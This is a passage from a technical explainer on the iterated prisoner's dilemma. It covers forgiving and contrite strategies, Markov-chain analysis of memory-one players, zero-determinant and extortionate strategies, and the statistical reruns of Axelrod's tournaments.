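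The limit on how often a strategy can forgive defection depends on the payoffs. If P rises above 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the limit is set by the temptation to always defect rather than to alternate. The limit set by alternation is positive only if 2R is greater than T + S, which is the second condition for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Shorter matches leave less room for forgiveness because the retaliation may never come. When the match continues with probability w, the limit set by alternation becomes 1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S)). It is 0.26 at w = 0.9 and reaches zero at w = 2/3, the threshold found earlier for tit for tat.

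The next table compares four levels of forgiveness. The second column gives the average for two copies with a 1% error rate, and the other columns assume no errors.

| Forgiveness q | Against its own copy, 1% errors | Against always defect | Always defect earns | An alternating player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
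| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

Most of the benefit against a copy comes from raising q from 0 to 0.1. Raising it further to 1/3 gains 0.06 points a round against a copy and loses 0.23 against always defect. So 1/3 is best for a group of players who all use the strategy and want to keep defection unprofitable. In a tournament with rare errors and several defectors, a smaller value could easily score more.

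Molander's claim about exploitation needs qualifying. An opponent can't raise its own score by defecting against a player who forgives a third of defections, but it can still do that player a lot of damage. Over 200 rounds, always defect would beat this generous player by about 469 points to 133, but would beat tit for tat by only 5 points.

When the generous player meets Joss, the formula gives long-run cooperation rates of 0.83 and 0.75, and payoffs of 2.54 and 2.96 points a round, respectively. Both do far better than tit for tat and Joss do against each other, where each ends up with 1 point a round. Joss scores more than the generous player, but would have done slightly better by returning every cooperation.

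### Correcting mistakes without chance

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) suggest in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that the unpredictability of generous tit for tat could be a drawback as well as a strength in public policy, where random decisions are unpopular. This matters little in a computer tournament, where any program can draw random numbers, but it raises the theoretical question of whether forgiveness has to be random to be safe from exploitation. Tit for two tats forgives predictably, and Tester took advantage of that.

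Contrite tit for tat, which goes back to Sugden, is a deterministic way to recover from mistakes. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version in which each player has a good or bad standing. A player gains good standing by cooperating and keeps it when defecting against a player in bad standing. Any other defection leads to bad standing. Contrite tit for tat defects only when it is in good standing and its opponent is not. After a mistake, the player at fault accepts one round of punishment, and then both cooperate again.

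Standing can depend on events arbitrarily far back, so no strategy with a fixed number of rounds of memory can keep track of it. Yi and colleagues asked what a player can do by looking only at the last two rounds. They set three criteria:

- Efficiency: two copies must earn an average that approaches R as errors become rarer.
- Defensibility: no opponent may earn more than the player in any cycle of moves that can repeat.
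- Distinguishability: the player must earn strictly more than always cooperate when the two meet, even as errors become rarer.

No deterministic strategy with one round of memory meets all three criteria. Tit for tat fails on efficiency, and win-stay, lose-shift fails on defensibility. Yi and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory and found four that meet all three. These four differ only in how they respond to two rare histories. Only one of them also recovers when both players make a mistake in the same round.

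The rule, which they call TFT-ATFT, normally plays tit for tat. After its own mistake it does the opposite of the opponent's last move, until both players cooperate again or the opponent has defected twice in a row against its cooperation. It differs from tit for tat after only five of the sixteen possible histories. Between two copies, a single mistake leads to these moves:

| Round | Player who made the mistake | Other player |
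|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (mistake) | C |
| 2 | D | D |
| 3 | C | D |
| 4 | C | C |

The player defects a second time because, with only two rounds of memory, it can't apologise at once, though that would be quicker. If it cooperated in round 2, its own last two moves would be D, C and the opponent's C, D. The same record appears in an ordinary exchange of retaliation, where the player has to answer the latest defection to remain safe. Defecting again creates a record that normal play never produces. An opponent can't create that record at will, so it can't trigger the forgiving moves on purpose.

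In *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, Murase and Baek (2019) reduced the rule to a machine with four states, two for playing tit for tat and two for making up for a mistake. It leaves out most of the moves that errors cause.

The rule's drawback is that it recovers slowly. The table compares it with the other strategies when the error rate ε is small.

| Strategy | Points lost per round against its own copy | Always defect earns against it | It earns against always cooperate |
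|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2ε | 1 | 3 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 3ε | 2.33 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5ε | 3 | 4 |
| TFT-ATFT | 9ε | 1 | 3.67 |

Two thirds of the 9ε loss comes from the three bad rounds in the sequence above, in which each player loses 3 points. The rest comes from second mistakes during the recovery, which can send the pair into steady defection or alternation that only another mistake can end. At a 1% error rate, two TFT-ATFT players average about 2.91 points, much better than two tit for tat players but less than two generous players. However, always defect gains almost nothing against TFT-ATFT.

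TFT-ATFT also corrects only its own mistakes. If the opponent defects by mistake while TFT-ATFT is playing ordinary tit for tat, the two take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. The rule also assumes that errors are rare and that matches are long compared with the time between errors. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that either assumption could seriously limit its use.

Both deterministic rules also rely on the players agreeing about what happened. If one contrite player wrongly believes that the other is in bad standing, they start feuding as two tit-for-tat players would. Yi and colleagues argue that TFT-ATFT can recover from a misread move, but only if misreadings are much rarer than slips, because the recovery may have to wait for a slip. Generous tit for tat doesn't require this agreement, since it forgives a third of the defections it sees, whatever caused them.

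## Strategies that respond to both players' last moves

Grim and win-stay, lose-shift respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's, so the formulas for reactive strategies do not cover them. Those formulas multiply the two players' cooperation rates, which works only because reactive players' moves in each round are independent. Two memory-one players can both respond to the same outcome, so their next moves may be correlated. Scoring their matches therefore requires knowing how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

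### The transition matrix

Suppose the first player uses the vector (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) and the second uses (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄). Each player's outcomes are written with that player's own move first, so CD for the first player is DC for the second. After this outcome, the first player cooperates with probability p₂ and the second with probability q₃. If the moves are reversed, the probabilities are p₃ and q₂.

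Given the last outcome, the players choose their moves independently, so the probability of each next outcome is the product of the probabilities of the two moves. In the table, the first player's move is listed first.

| Last outcome | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
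| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

This is the transition matrix M of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let v hold the long-run shares of rounds spent in CC, CD, DC and DD. One more round must leave these shares unchanged, so vM = v, and they must add up to 1. These conditions give the stationary distribution, and with the usual payoffs the average scores are

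- 3v(CC) + 5v(DC) + v(DD) for the first player, and
- 3v(CC) + 5v(CD) + v(DD) for the second.

Nowak and Sigmund used this method in 1993 when they found that win-stay, lose-shift could outperform tit for tat in evolving populations.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players with a 1% error rate each have the vector (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). If the second player defects by mistake, the pair goes from CD to DD and then back to CC. Each of these two steps has a probability of about 0.98, the chance that neither player errs in that round.

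The players make different moves in the next round with probability 0.0198 whatever the last outcome was, so CD and DC each make up 0.99% of rounds. DD makes up 1.95%, almost as much as CD and DC together, because nearly every mismatch leads to one round of mutual defection. The remaining 96.07% of rounds are CC, and each player averages 2.951 points a round.

Each player cooperates in 97.06% of rounds, and both cooperate in 96.07%. If their moves were independent, both would cooperate in 94.2% of rounds, so a score calculated by multiplying their individual cooperation rates would be wrong.

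### One stationary distribution or several

Nowak notes that the stationary distribution is unique if all the probabilities in both vectors lie strictly between 0 and 1. Any outcome can then follow any other in a single round, which makes the effect of the opening die out. If two matches between the same players start from different outcomes, the random draws can be set up so that both matches reach the same outcome in the next round with a probability of at least the sum of the smallest entries in the four columns. Once the matches coincide, they can share every later draw and stay together. For the two win-stay, lose-shift players the sum is 0.02, so the chance that the matches still differ falls by at least 2% a round.

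In a match between deterministic strategies, each row of the matrix has a single 1 and three zeros. The three cycles of two tit-for-tat players correspond to the distributions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, ½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). These distributions and any mixture of them satisfy vM = v, so the equation allows any average payoff from 1 to 3. Only the opening moves determine which one the players get.

A probabilistic strategy can have the same problem. Grofman's program from Axelrod's first tournament has the vector (1, 2/7, 2/7, 1). Against grim, mutual cooperation lasts forever once it starts. After any other outcome, grim defects forever, and the long-run averages are 3.33 for grim and 0.42 for Grofman's program. Both programs open with cooperation, so they always cooperated with each other in the tournament. Vectors made up entirely of zeros and ones do not always cause this problem, since tit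 for tat against always defect has only one stationary distribution, permanent mutual defection.

### Automata with random moves

The method also works for machines with internal states that choose their moves or their next states at random. The Markov chain then runs over pairs of machine states, one for each player, as the cycles of deterministic machines do.

The mathematician Daniel Ashlock used such chains to compute a strategy's "fingerprint", its scores against a whole family of randomised opponents, so that strategies could be compared. Axelrod-Python's *Fingerprint*, part of the documentation for an open-source library of prisoner's dilemma strategies, describes the procedure. The user picks a strategy as the probe and adds noise, so that it cooperates with probability x and defects with probability y regardless of earlier moves, and otherwise makes its usual move. The fingerprint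 gives the tested strategy's average score against this noisy probe for every x and y. When x + y exceeds 1, the definition instead uses a probe that always makes the opposite move to the original, with noise probabilities 1 − y and 1 − x.

If the probe is tit for tat, the noisy version returns cooperation with probability 1 − y and forgives defection with probability x. It is the reactive strategy (1 − y, x), and the swap for large x and y leads to the same expression. The fingerprint therefore gives a strategy's score against every point in the square of reactive strategies. For win-stay, lose-shift in an infinite match, solving the four-outcome chain gives

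[3x(1 − x) + 5y(1 − y) + y(1 − x)] / [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y) + 2y(1 − x)].

The formula gives 0/0 at x = y = 0, where the probe is pure tit for tat, and at x = 1, y = 0, where it always cooperates. At both points, win-stay, lose-shift has more than one possible cycle against the probe. Axelrod-Python's example gives a score of 3 at x = y = 0 because its matches last ten rounds and both players open with cooperation.

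The next table shows long-run scores at three points of the square.

| Strategy | x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | x = 0.3, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.69 | 1.69 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.61 | 1.89 |
| Grim | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| Always defect | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift score the same wherever x equals y. Grim and always defect score the same wherever y is above 0, since the probe sooner or later defects unprovoked and grim then never cooperates again. Their fingerprints differ only along the edge y = 0, although their scores in a finite match would also differ close to that edge. A fingerprint can therefore miss a large difference in behaviour if the probe does not trigger it.

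*The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model* (Tsang, 2010) uses machines with random moves as probes and records how often each pair of moves occurs instead of the score. The aim is to compare players automatically, regardless of how they are programmed.

### Forcing a relation between the two scores

Around 2011, William Press, a computational scientist, was searching the memory-one game for stable pairs of strategies when his program kept crashing. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recalls that the crashes occurred at points that all lay on one plane. The program relied on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which was false on this plane. Press took the puzzle to the physicist Freeman Dyson,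 who worked out the general result in a day.

The result needs only the first player's vector. In any round, the first player's probability of cooperating is the sum of the probabilities of CC and CD. In the next round it is p₁ times the probability of CC, plus p₂ times that of CD, plus p₃ times that of DC, plus p₄ times that of DD. From one round to the next, it therefore changes by the average of the four numbers

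(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄),

weighted by the probabilities of the four outcomes. Adding up these changes over a whole match leaves only the last probability minus the first, which lies between −1 and 1. In a long match, the average change per round must therefore be zero. The argument makes no assumption about what the second player does.

Now suppose the first player chooses the vector so that, for each outcome, the matching number equals

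α × own payoff + β × opponent's payoff + γ.

Since the four numbers average zero, the long-run scores s and s′ must satisfy αs + βs′ + γ = 0, a linear relation forced by the first player. Press and Dyson (2012) derived this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* by writing the scores as determinants in which one column depends only on the first player's strategy. The right choice of that column makes the determinant zero, which is why these are called zero-determinant strategies.

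*Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) gives the shorter proof, which adds up the changes. The proof also covers opponents whose averages never converge, and it gives a limit on how far the scores can deviate from the relation in a match of any length.

Tit for tat is the simplest example. Its four numbers are (0, −1, 1, 0), each a fifth of the corresponding payoff difference between the two players, (0, −5, 5, 0). The difference must therefore average zero in the long run, and the players' expected totals in any finite match can differ by at most 5 points, as counting defections showed earlier. This holds even if the players' own averages never settle. In Ueda's example, the opponent cooperates for two rounds, defects for six, cooperates for eighteen, and keeps tripling the length each time. Both players' running averages then swing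 forever between about 1.5 and 2.5, but the difference between them still tends to zero.

The memory-one vectors that force equal scores are (1, 1 − 5φ, 5φ, 0), where φ is above 0 and at most 1/5. The only deterministic one is tit for tat, at φ = 1/5. At φ = 1/10 the vector is (1, ½, ½, 0), so the player cooperates with probability ½ after any round in which exactly one player defected. Equal scores can still be low, as the matches between two tit-for-tat players showed.

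A player can also fix the opponent's average score, whatever the opponent does. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described such strategies, called equalizers, in 1997. The vector (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds the opponent to an average of 2. Against an opponent that always defects, the equalizer cooperates a quarter of the time, so the opponent averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. Against one that always cooperates, it cooperates two thirds of the time, and the opponent again averages 2. The equalizer itself averages 0.75 against the defector and 3.67 against the cooperator. Ueda proves that the opponent's expected total after any number of rounds n is within 3 points of 2n, and confirms this with a million simulated matches against a random player.

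With the usual payoffs, a player can fix the opponent's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, but cannot fix its own. The only vector that satisfies the equations for fixing its own score is (1, 1, 0, 0), a strategy that repeats its own first move forever and enforces nothing. Press suggested that two players could each set the other's score to 3 and threaten to lower it if the other stopped doing the same. Neither would gain by cheating, but an opponent with a fixed score also has no reason to cooperate.

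Zero-determinant strategies rely on an exact equality, which makes them fragile. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, add a cost for players whose actions conflict with what they think is right, and prove that zero-determinant strategies then no longer exist. Players can still enforce inequalities, for example by keeping the opponent's average payoff below a given value or by scoring more than the opponent.

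### Extortion

An extortionate strategy forces its surplus over the mutual-defection payoff P to be χ times the opponent's surplus, where χ is greater than 1. Press and Dyson choose the vector so that the four numbers equal

φ × [(own payoff − P) − χ × (opponent's payoff − P)].

With the usual payoffs and χ = 3, the expression in square brackets is −4 after CC, −13 after CD, 7 after DC and 0 after DD. All four probabilities stay between 0 and 1 if φ is at most 1/13. At half that maximum, φ = 1/26, multiplying the four values by φ gives (−2/13, −1/2, 7/26, 0). Adding 1 to the first two gives the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

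Against always cooperate, only CC and DC occur. The extortioner leaves CC with probability 2/13 and leaves DC with probability 7/26, so the players spend 7/11 of the rounds in CC and 4/11 in DC. The extortioner averages

3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73,

and the cooperator averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses over P are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of exactly three. The ratio is the same against other opponents, but the amounts differ greatly.

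| Opponent | Extortioner's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Generous tit for tat, q = 1/3 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Tit for tat, grim or always defect | 1 | 1 |
| A copy of itself | 1 | 1 |

The extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so if the opponent doesn't either, mutual defection continues once it occurs. Tit for tat's result also follows from the relations the two strategies enforce. Tit for tat makes the players' surpluses equal, while the extortioner makes its own three times the opponent's, so both must be zero.

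An opponent maximises its own score by cooperating fully, which also gives the extortioner its highest score. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that started from constant defection and changed their vectors in small steps that raised their own scores. With χ = 5, all ten runs ended with the extortioner at 3.94 and the opponent at 1.59. Press and Dyson had numerical evidence that this always happens with these payoffs, but no proof. A larger χ does not always help the extortioner, because as its best score approaches 13/3, the opponent's falls towards 1, which leaves the opponent no reason to cooperate.

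An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead defect and hold out for better terms. The match then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the extortioner never reconsiders, holding out only lowers both players' scores.

### What longer memory does and does not change

Press and Dyson prove that a player gains nothing by remembering more than one round against an opponent who uses a memory-one strategy. For any strategy the player might use, however long its memory, some memory-one strategy would give both players the same long-run scores. This replacement cooperates after each outcome as often as the original does on average after that outcome. The opponent responds only to the last outcome, so the older history behind the player's moves doesn't affect how the opponent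 plays.

For example, suppose tit for two tats plays random. It always cooperates after random cooperates. After CD, it defects only if random also defected in the round before, which happens a third of the time, so it cooperates with probability 2/3. After DD, it always defects, because random must have defected twice in a row. Its stand-in is therefore (1, 2/3, 1, 0), which, like the original, cooperates in three quarters of the rounds.

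However, the stand-in depends on the opponent. Against a player that defects in every second round, tit for two tats never retaliates, so its stand-in is always cooperate. Against always defect, tit for two tats ends up defecting in every round. No single memory-one vector reproduces all three matches, so the theorem does not reduce a round robin to memory-one strategies. But it does explain why every memory-one strategy has a best reply that is also memory-one.

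*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) uses such averages to detect extortion in actual matches. It calculates how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and measures how far these rates are from those of an extortionate strategy. The test works for any program, however much memory it uses, and identified extortionate play in a tournament of 204 strategies.

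Longer memory also gives no extra power to a player trying to enforce a relation. Dimou and McAvoy studied which relations a player can enforce when each match has a fixed chance of continuing. They found that if any strategy, however complex, can enforce a relation, so can one that looks only at the opponent's last move and the player's own probability of cooperating in that round. If the quantity to control is a sum of one term for each player's move, the opponent's last move is enough.

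### Stewart and Plotkin's tournament

In 2012, the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered two zero-determinant strategies in a round robin of 19 strategies. The others included many well-known rules, such as always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and random, and several programs that test their opponents by defecting early. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists most of the rankings, but notes that Stewart and Plotkin did not fully specify how they wrote some of the programs.

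| Strategy | Vector | Place by average score | Place by matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit for tat | (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 2 | 18 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 7 | 13 |
| Random | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 8 | 8 |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 11 |
| Hard Joss | (0.9, 0, 1, 0) | 16 | 4 |
| Extort-2 | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 18 | 2 |

Extort-2 is an extortioner with χ = 2. It won more matches than any strategy except always defect, which can never lose a match. However, it came second to last on points.

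ZDGTFT-2, the winner on points, is a zero-determinant strategy built around mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection. It forces its average score to fall short of 3 points by twice as much as the opponent's does, so an opponent can raise its own score to 3 only by raising ZDGTFT-2's to 3 too. ZDGTFT-2 never outscores an opponent that averages less than 3, which is why it won so few matches. It protects itself slightly better than generous tit for tat does. Against always defect, it earns 0.78 points a round to the opponent's 1.89, while generous tit for tat at q = 1/3 earns 0.67 to the opponent's 2.33.

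When the two zero-determinant entrants meet, the linear relations they enforce determine both scores. Extort-2 beats ZDGTFT-2 by an average of 7/3 to 5/3 points per round, but two copies of ZDGTFT-2 earn 3 each, while two copies of Extort-2 earn 1 each.

Dyson took the contrast between points and wins to mean that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution. This would follow if players reproduced according to matches won, but in the usual evolutionary models they reproduce according to points.

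### Extortioners in a population

In the same Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the phrase "evolutionary opponent". The opponent that Press and Dyson describe adapts individually, whereas evolution happens in a population. As a successful strategy becomes more common in the population, its players meet each other more often. If two players each insist on twice the other's surplus, neither gets any.

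The scores of Extort-2 and ZDGTFT-2 show how much population size matters. Suppose a population of N players uses only these two strategies and everyone plays a long match against everyone else. ZDGTFT-2 players then average

2(N − 3) / (3(N − 1))

points a round more than Extort-2 players, whatever the mix. In a population of two, the extortioner leads by 2/3 of a point, because it meets only the player it exploits. At three the strategies tie, and in any larger population the generous one leads.

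Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity*, found that among zero-determinant strategies, selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which resist replacement by extortioners, even when evolution can draw on all memory-one strategies. According to *The Art of War*, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that zero-determinant strategies are unstable in general, but can do well if they can identify their opponents and treat their own kind differently. Identifying opponents requires information that a memory-one vector cannot hold.

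Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners persist only in very small populations but help cooperation emerge in larger ones. The scores above suggest how. In a population of defectors, a player who always cooperates earns 0 while the defectors earn 1 from each other, so cooperation cannot spread. An extortioner also earns 1 against a defector, so it can become common by chance. Once it has, a player who always cooperates earns 1.91 against extortioners, which earn only 1 from each other, so cooperation can start to grow.

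In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) estimated how often a single newcomer would take over a population that used another strategy. They tested 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. In each step, one player was chosen to reproduce with a probability proportional to its score, and its offspring replaced a random player. An extortioner with χ = 4 ranked sixteenth in populations of two, but zero-determinant strategies were not particularly effective in larger populations.

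Many of the strategies that did well used the whole history of the match. The ones that best resisted newcomers had a handshake, a fixed opening that lets copies of a strategy recognise each other. One of them, produced by an evolutionary algorithm, opens with C, C, D and then cooperates only if the opponent has made the same moves. This is consistent with the theorem on memory, because a handshake is useful for telling several kinds of opponent apart.

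### Recent work on memory and chance

Some deterministic strategies with longer memories cooperate with their own copies and never let an opponent outscore them. An extortioner also never ends up behind, but it earns only P against its own copy. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched deterministic strategies that remember three rounds and found that a tiny fraction have both properties, which makes them "friendly rivals". One of these, CAPRI, resisted replacement at every population size and every ratio of benefit to cost.

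*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) found that in infinitely repeated games without errors, longer memory made cooperation easier to support, and strategies that remembered both players' moves did better than those that remembered only the opponent's. The advantage of longer memory depends on the length of the match, because short matches provide too little history to use.

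In Nowak's 2026 simulations of populations of 1,000 players with frequent mutations, memory-one strategies with freely varying probabilities reached the highest possible average payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas he tried. The sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, with a small error rate, did not reach it in all of them. The 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds did, so a second round of memory could replace chance in these simulations.

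Chance helps memory-one players partly because it can lead identical players to make different moves. If T is 7 instead of 5, two players score more by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating. Without errors, two copies of a deterministic strategy always make the same move, so they can never start taking turns. Nowak's strategy (½, 0, 1, ½) flips a coin after CC or DD and swaps moves after CD or DC. Two copies get different results half the time, so on average they start taking turns after two rounds of coin flips.

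## How chance affects tournament scores

A round robin among deterministic strategies needs only one run, because a second would give the same scores. If even one entrant uses chance, its opponents' scores become random variables, with an average and a spread, and two runs of the same tournament can have different winners.

### Expected scores and simulated averages

If both players in a match have short memories, the formulas for reactive and memory-one strategies give their expected scores exactly. For longer programs, researchers usually simulate the match many times and average the results. This average only estimates the expected score, and a new set of simulations gives a slightly different estimate.

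Tit for tat's expected score against random is about 449 points over 200 rounds. The score of a single match has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, of about 14.6 points. The standard deviation of an average over n independent matches, called the standard error, is smaller by a factor of √n. For Axelrod's five matches it is 14.6/√5, or about 6.5 points. His average of 441 was 8 points below the expected score, which is unremarkable because the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

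Scores vary more when one random move can affect many later rounds. Tit for tat's score against Joss has a standard deviation of about 34 points, because the score depends on how soon Joss's random defections end cooperation.

| Matches averaged | 1 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error against Joss, in points | 34 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Halving the error takes four times as many matches, so five runs were few. But each program's result in Axelrod's first tournament was an average over fifteen opponents, so an error of 15 points against Joss changed tit for tat's result by only 1 point. Joss and random together gave that result a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the other programs that used chance added to it. Tit for tat's four-point lead over Tideman and Chieruzzi's program was larger than this error. Grofman's program beat Shubik's by only one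 point, though, and another five runs could easily have reversed their order.

An exact formula has no sampling error, but it must account for the length of the match. Tit for tat's long-run score against Joss, for example, differs from its 200-round score.

If matches end at random, even deterministic strategies have random scores, because some matches last longer than others. Under the rules Axelrod announced for his second tournament, match length has a standard deviation of about 288 rounds, so the average of five lengths has a standard error of about 129 rounds. Axelrod's five lengths averaged 151 rounds, only about one standard error below the expected 289. He used the same five lengths for every pair, so every program played matches of the same lengths.

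### A rerun of the first tournament

Nobody can rerun Axelrod's first tournament exactly, because its code is lost. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019) describes an attempt by Vincent Knight, who helps maintain the Axelrod-Python library. Knight repeated the round robin 500 times, using versions of the fifteen programs that contributors had rebuilt from Axelrod's published descriptions. Grofman's program came first and tit for tat came eighth.

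The same eight nice programs as in 1980 took the first eight places, with similar scores. Below them, Graaskamp's program, Downing's and random finished in the same places as in 1980. The blog post's possible reasons for the different winner include too few repetitions in 1980 and errors in the rebuilt programs. Sampling error could swap neighbours in the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain the 1980 winner's fall from first to eighth.

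Differences between the programs are a better explanation. The rebuilt version of Grofman's program cooperates for two rounds and copies the opponent for the next five before it follows the rule given earlier. Contributors rebuilt Graaskamp's program last, partly because Axelrod's description of it refers to another strategy that he did not define precisely. In the original results, tit for tat would not have finished first without Graaskamp's program in the field, so a small mistake in rebuilding that program could change the winner.

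### The second tournament, 25,000 times

The Fortran programs entered in the second tournament survive on a University of Michigan website, but the code that ran the tournament does not. Knight and colleagues made only the changes that a modern compiler needs and connected the programs to the Axelrod-Python library, so they did not have to interpret any written descriptions. In each round, the library gives a program the last moves, both scores, the round number and a random number, and the program returns its next move.

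They had to guess one match length because Axelrod reported that the five lengths averaged 151 rounds but listed only four (63, 77, 151 and 308). They used 156, which makes the average exactly 151. Axelrod probably rounded the average, so any length from 154 to 158 would fit.

Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times, each time with five matches per pair. The table shows the programs that finished in the top eight in 1980.

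| Program | 1980 place | Rerun place | Points per round | Share of runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0 |
| Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.826 | 0 |
| Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| Graaskamp and Katzen | 6 | 9 | 2.810 | 1.0% |
| Weiner | 7 | 8 | 2.811 | 0 |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

Tit for tat had the highest expected score, but it lost more than a third of the tournament runs. Axelrod's published result came from one run, and Borufsen's program could well have won with different random numbers.

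A program's chance of winning depends on how much its score varies as well as on its average. The programs by Rob Cave, William Adams and Paul Harrington have the same average to three decimals, yet Harrington's won 2.3% of runs and Cave's won none. Harrington's program defects at random with increasing probability, so its scores vary widely and are sometimes far enough above its average for it to finish first. A steadier program with the same average may never score that high.

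Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, most by one to three places. Tester rose ten places, from 46th to 36th, and Champion's program fell ten.

### Why Champion's program fell

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the fall. Champion's program scored higher than the second- or third-placed program in only one of the 25,000 runs. The rerun's points per round, multiplied by 151 to give points per match, are also close to the 1980 scores of the other leading programs. Tit for tat averaged 434.6 points a match in the rerun and 434.7 in 1980, and Borufsen's program averaged 432.0 in the rerun and 431.8 in 1980. Champion's program averaged 421.4 in the rerun, down from 433.9.

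Knight and colleagues found a mistake in its code. From round 26 on, the program decides whether to retaliate by dividing the number of times the opponent has cooperated by the number of rounds played. It never resets the count of cooperations to zero at the start of a match. If the computer keeps the old value, the count soon exceeds the number of rounds in the new match. The program then calculates that the opponent has cooperated more than 100% of the time, and it goes on cooperating whatever the opponent does.

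Nobody knows whether this happened in 1980. If Axelrod ran each match separately, the count started at zero every time and the mistake had no effect. Compilers also differ in how they treat a variable with no starting value. Even if the count carried over, the program would have cooperated with steady defectors and scored fewer points, so the mistake does not obviously explain a higher score in 1980.

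The researchers corrected the mistake for their rerun. They also tried a new version of the program, written from Axelrod's description, and ran the tournament with and without matches between copies of the same program. Tit for tat came first every time, and Champion's program always moved furthest among the leaders. The remaining explanations are a difference between old and new compilers or a change to the code. Notes in the surviving file record edits from 1993, so it is not exactly the file Axelrod ran.

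### Adding entrants

Repeating a tournament reduces random error in the scores, but changing the entrants can change the expected scores. Knight and colleagues tested this with 209 strategies from the library that had not been in the original field. They played all 272 strategies against one another, 250 times at each match length. From the results, they worked out the winner of every field made up of the original 63 programs and one to four newcomers, about 78.8 million fields.

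| Newcomers | Fields | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | Another original program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The newcomers almost never won, so up to four extra entries would hardly have threatened the leaders. Knight and colleagues also write that one newcomer raises tit for tat's probability of winning to about 85%, but that figure is not comparable with the 63% above, which is a share of runs with the same entrants. The 85% is the share of fields that tit for tat won, 177 out of 209, with each winner decided by scores averaged over 250 repetitions. Averaging removes most of the luck, so a program with the higher expected score wins more often even if the newcomers make no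 difference.

The share falls with two and three newcomers and rises again with four, and Knight and colleagues do not explain why. All 78.8 million fields reuse the same simulated matches, so having that many fields does not reduce the sampling error in those matches.

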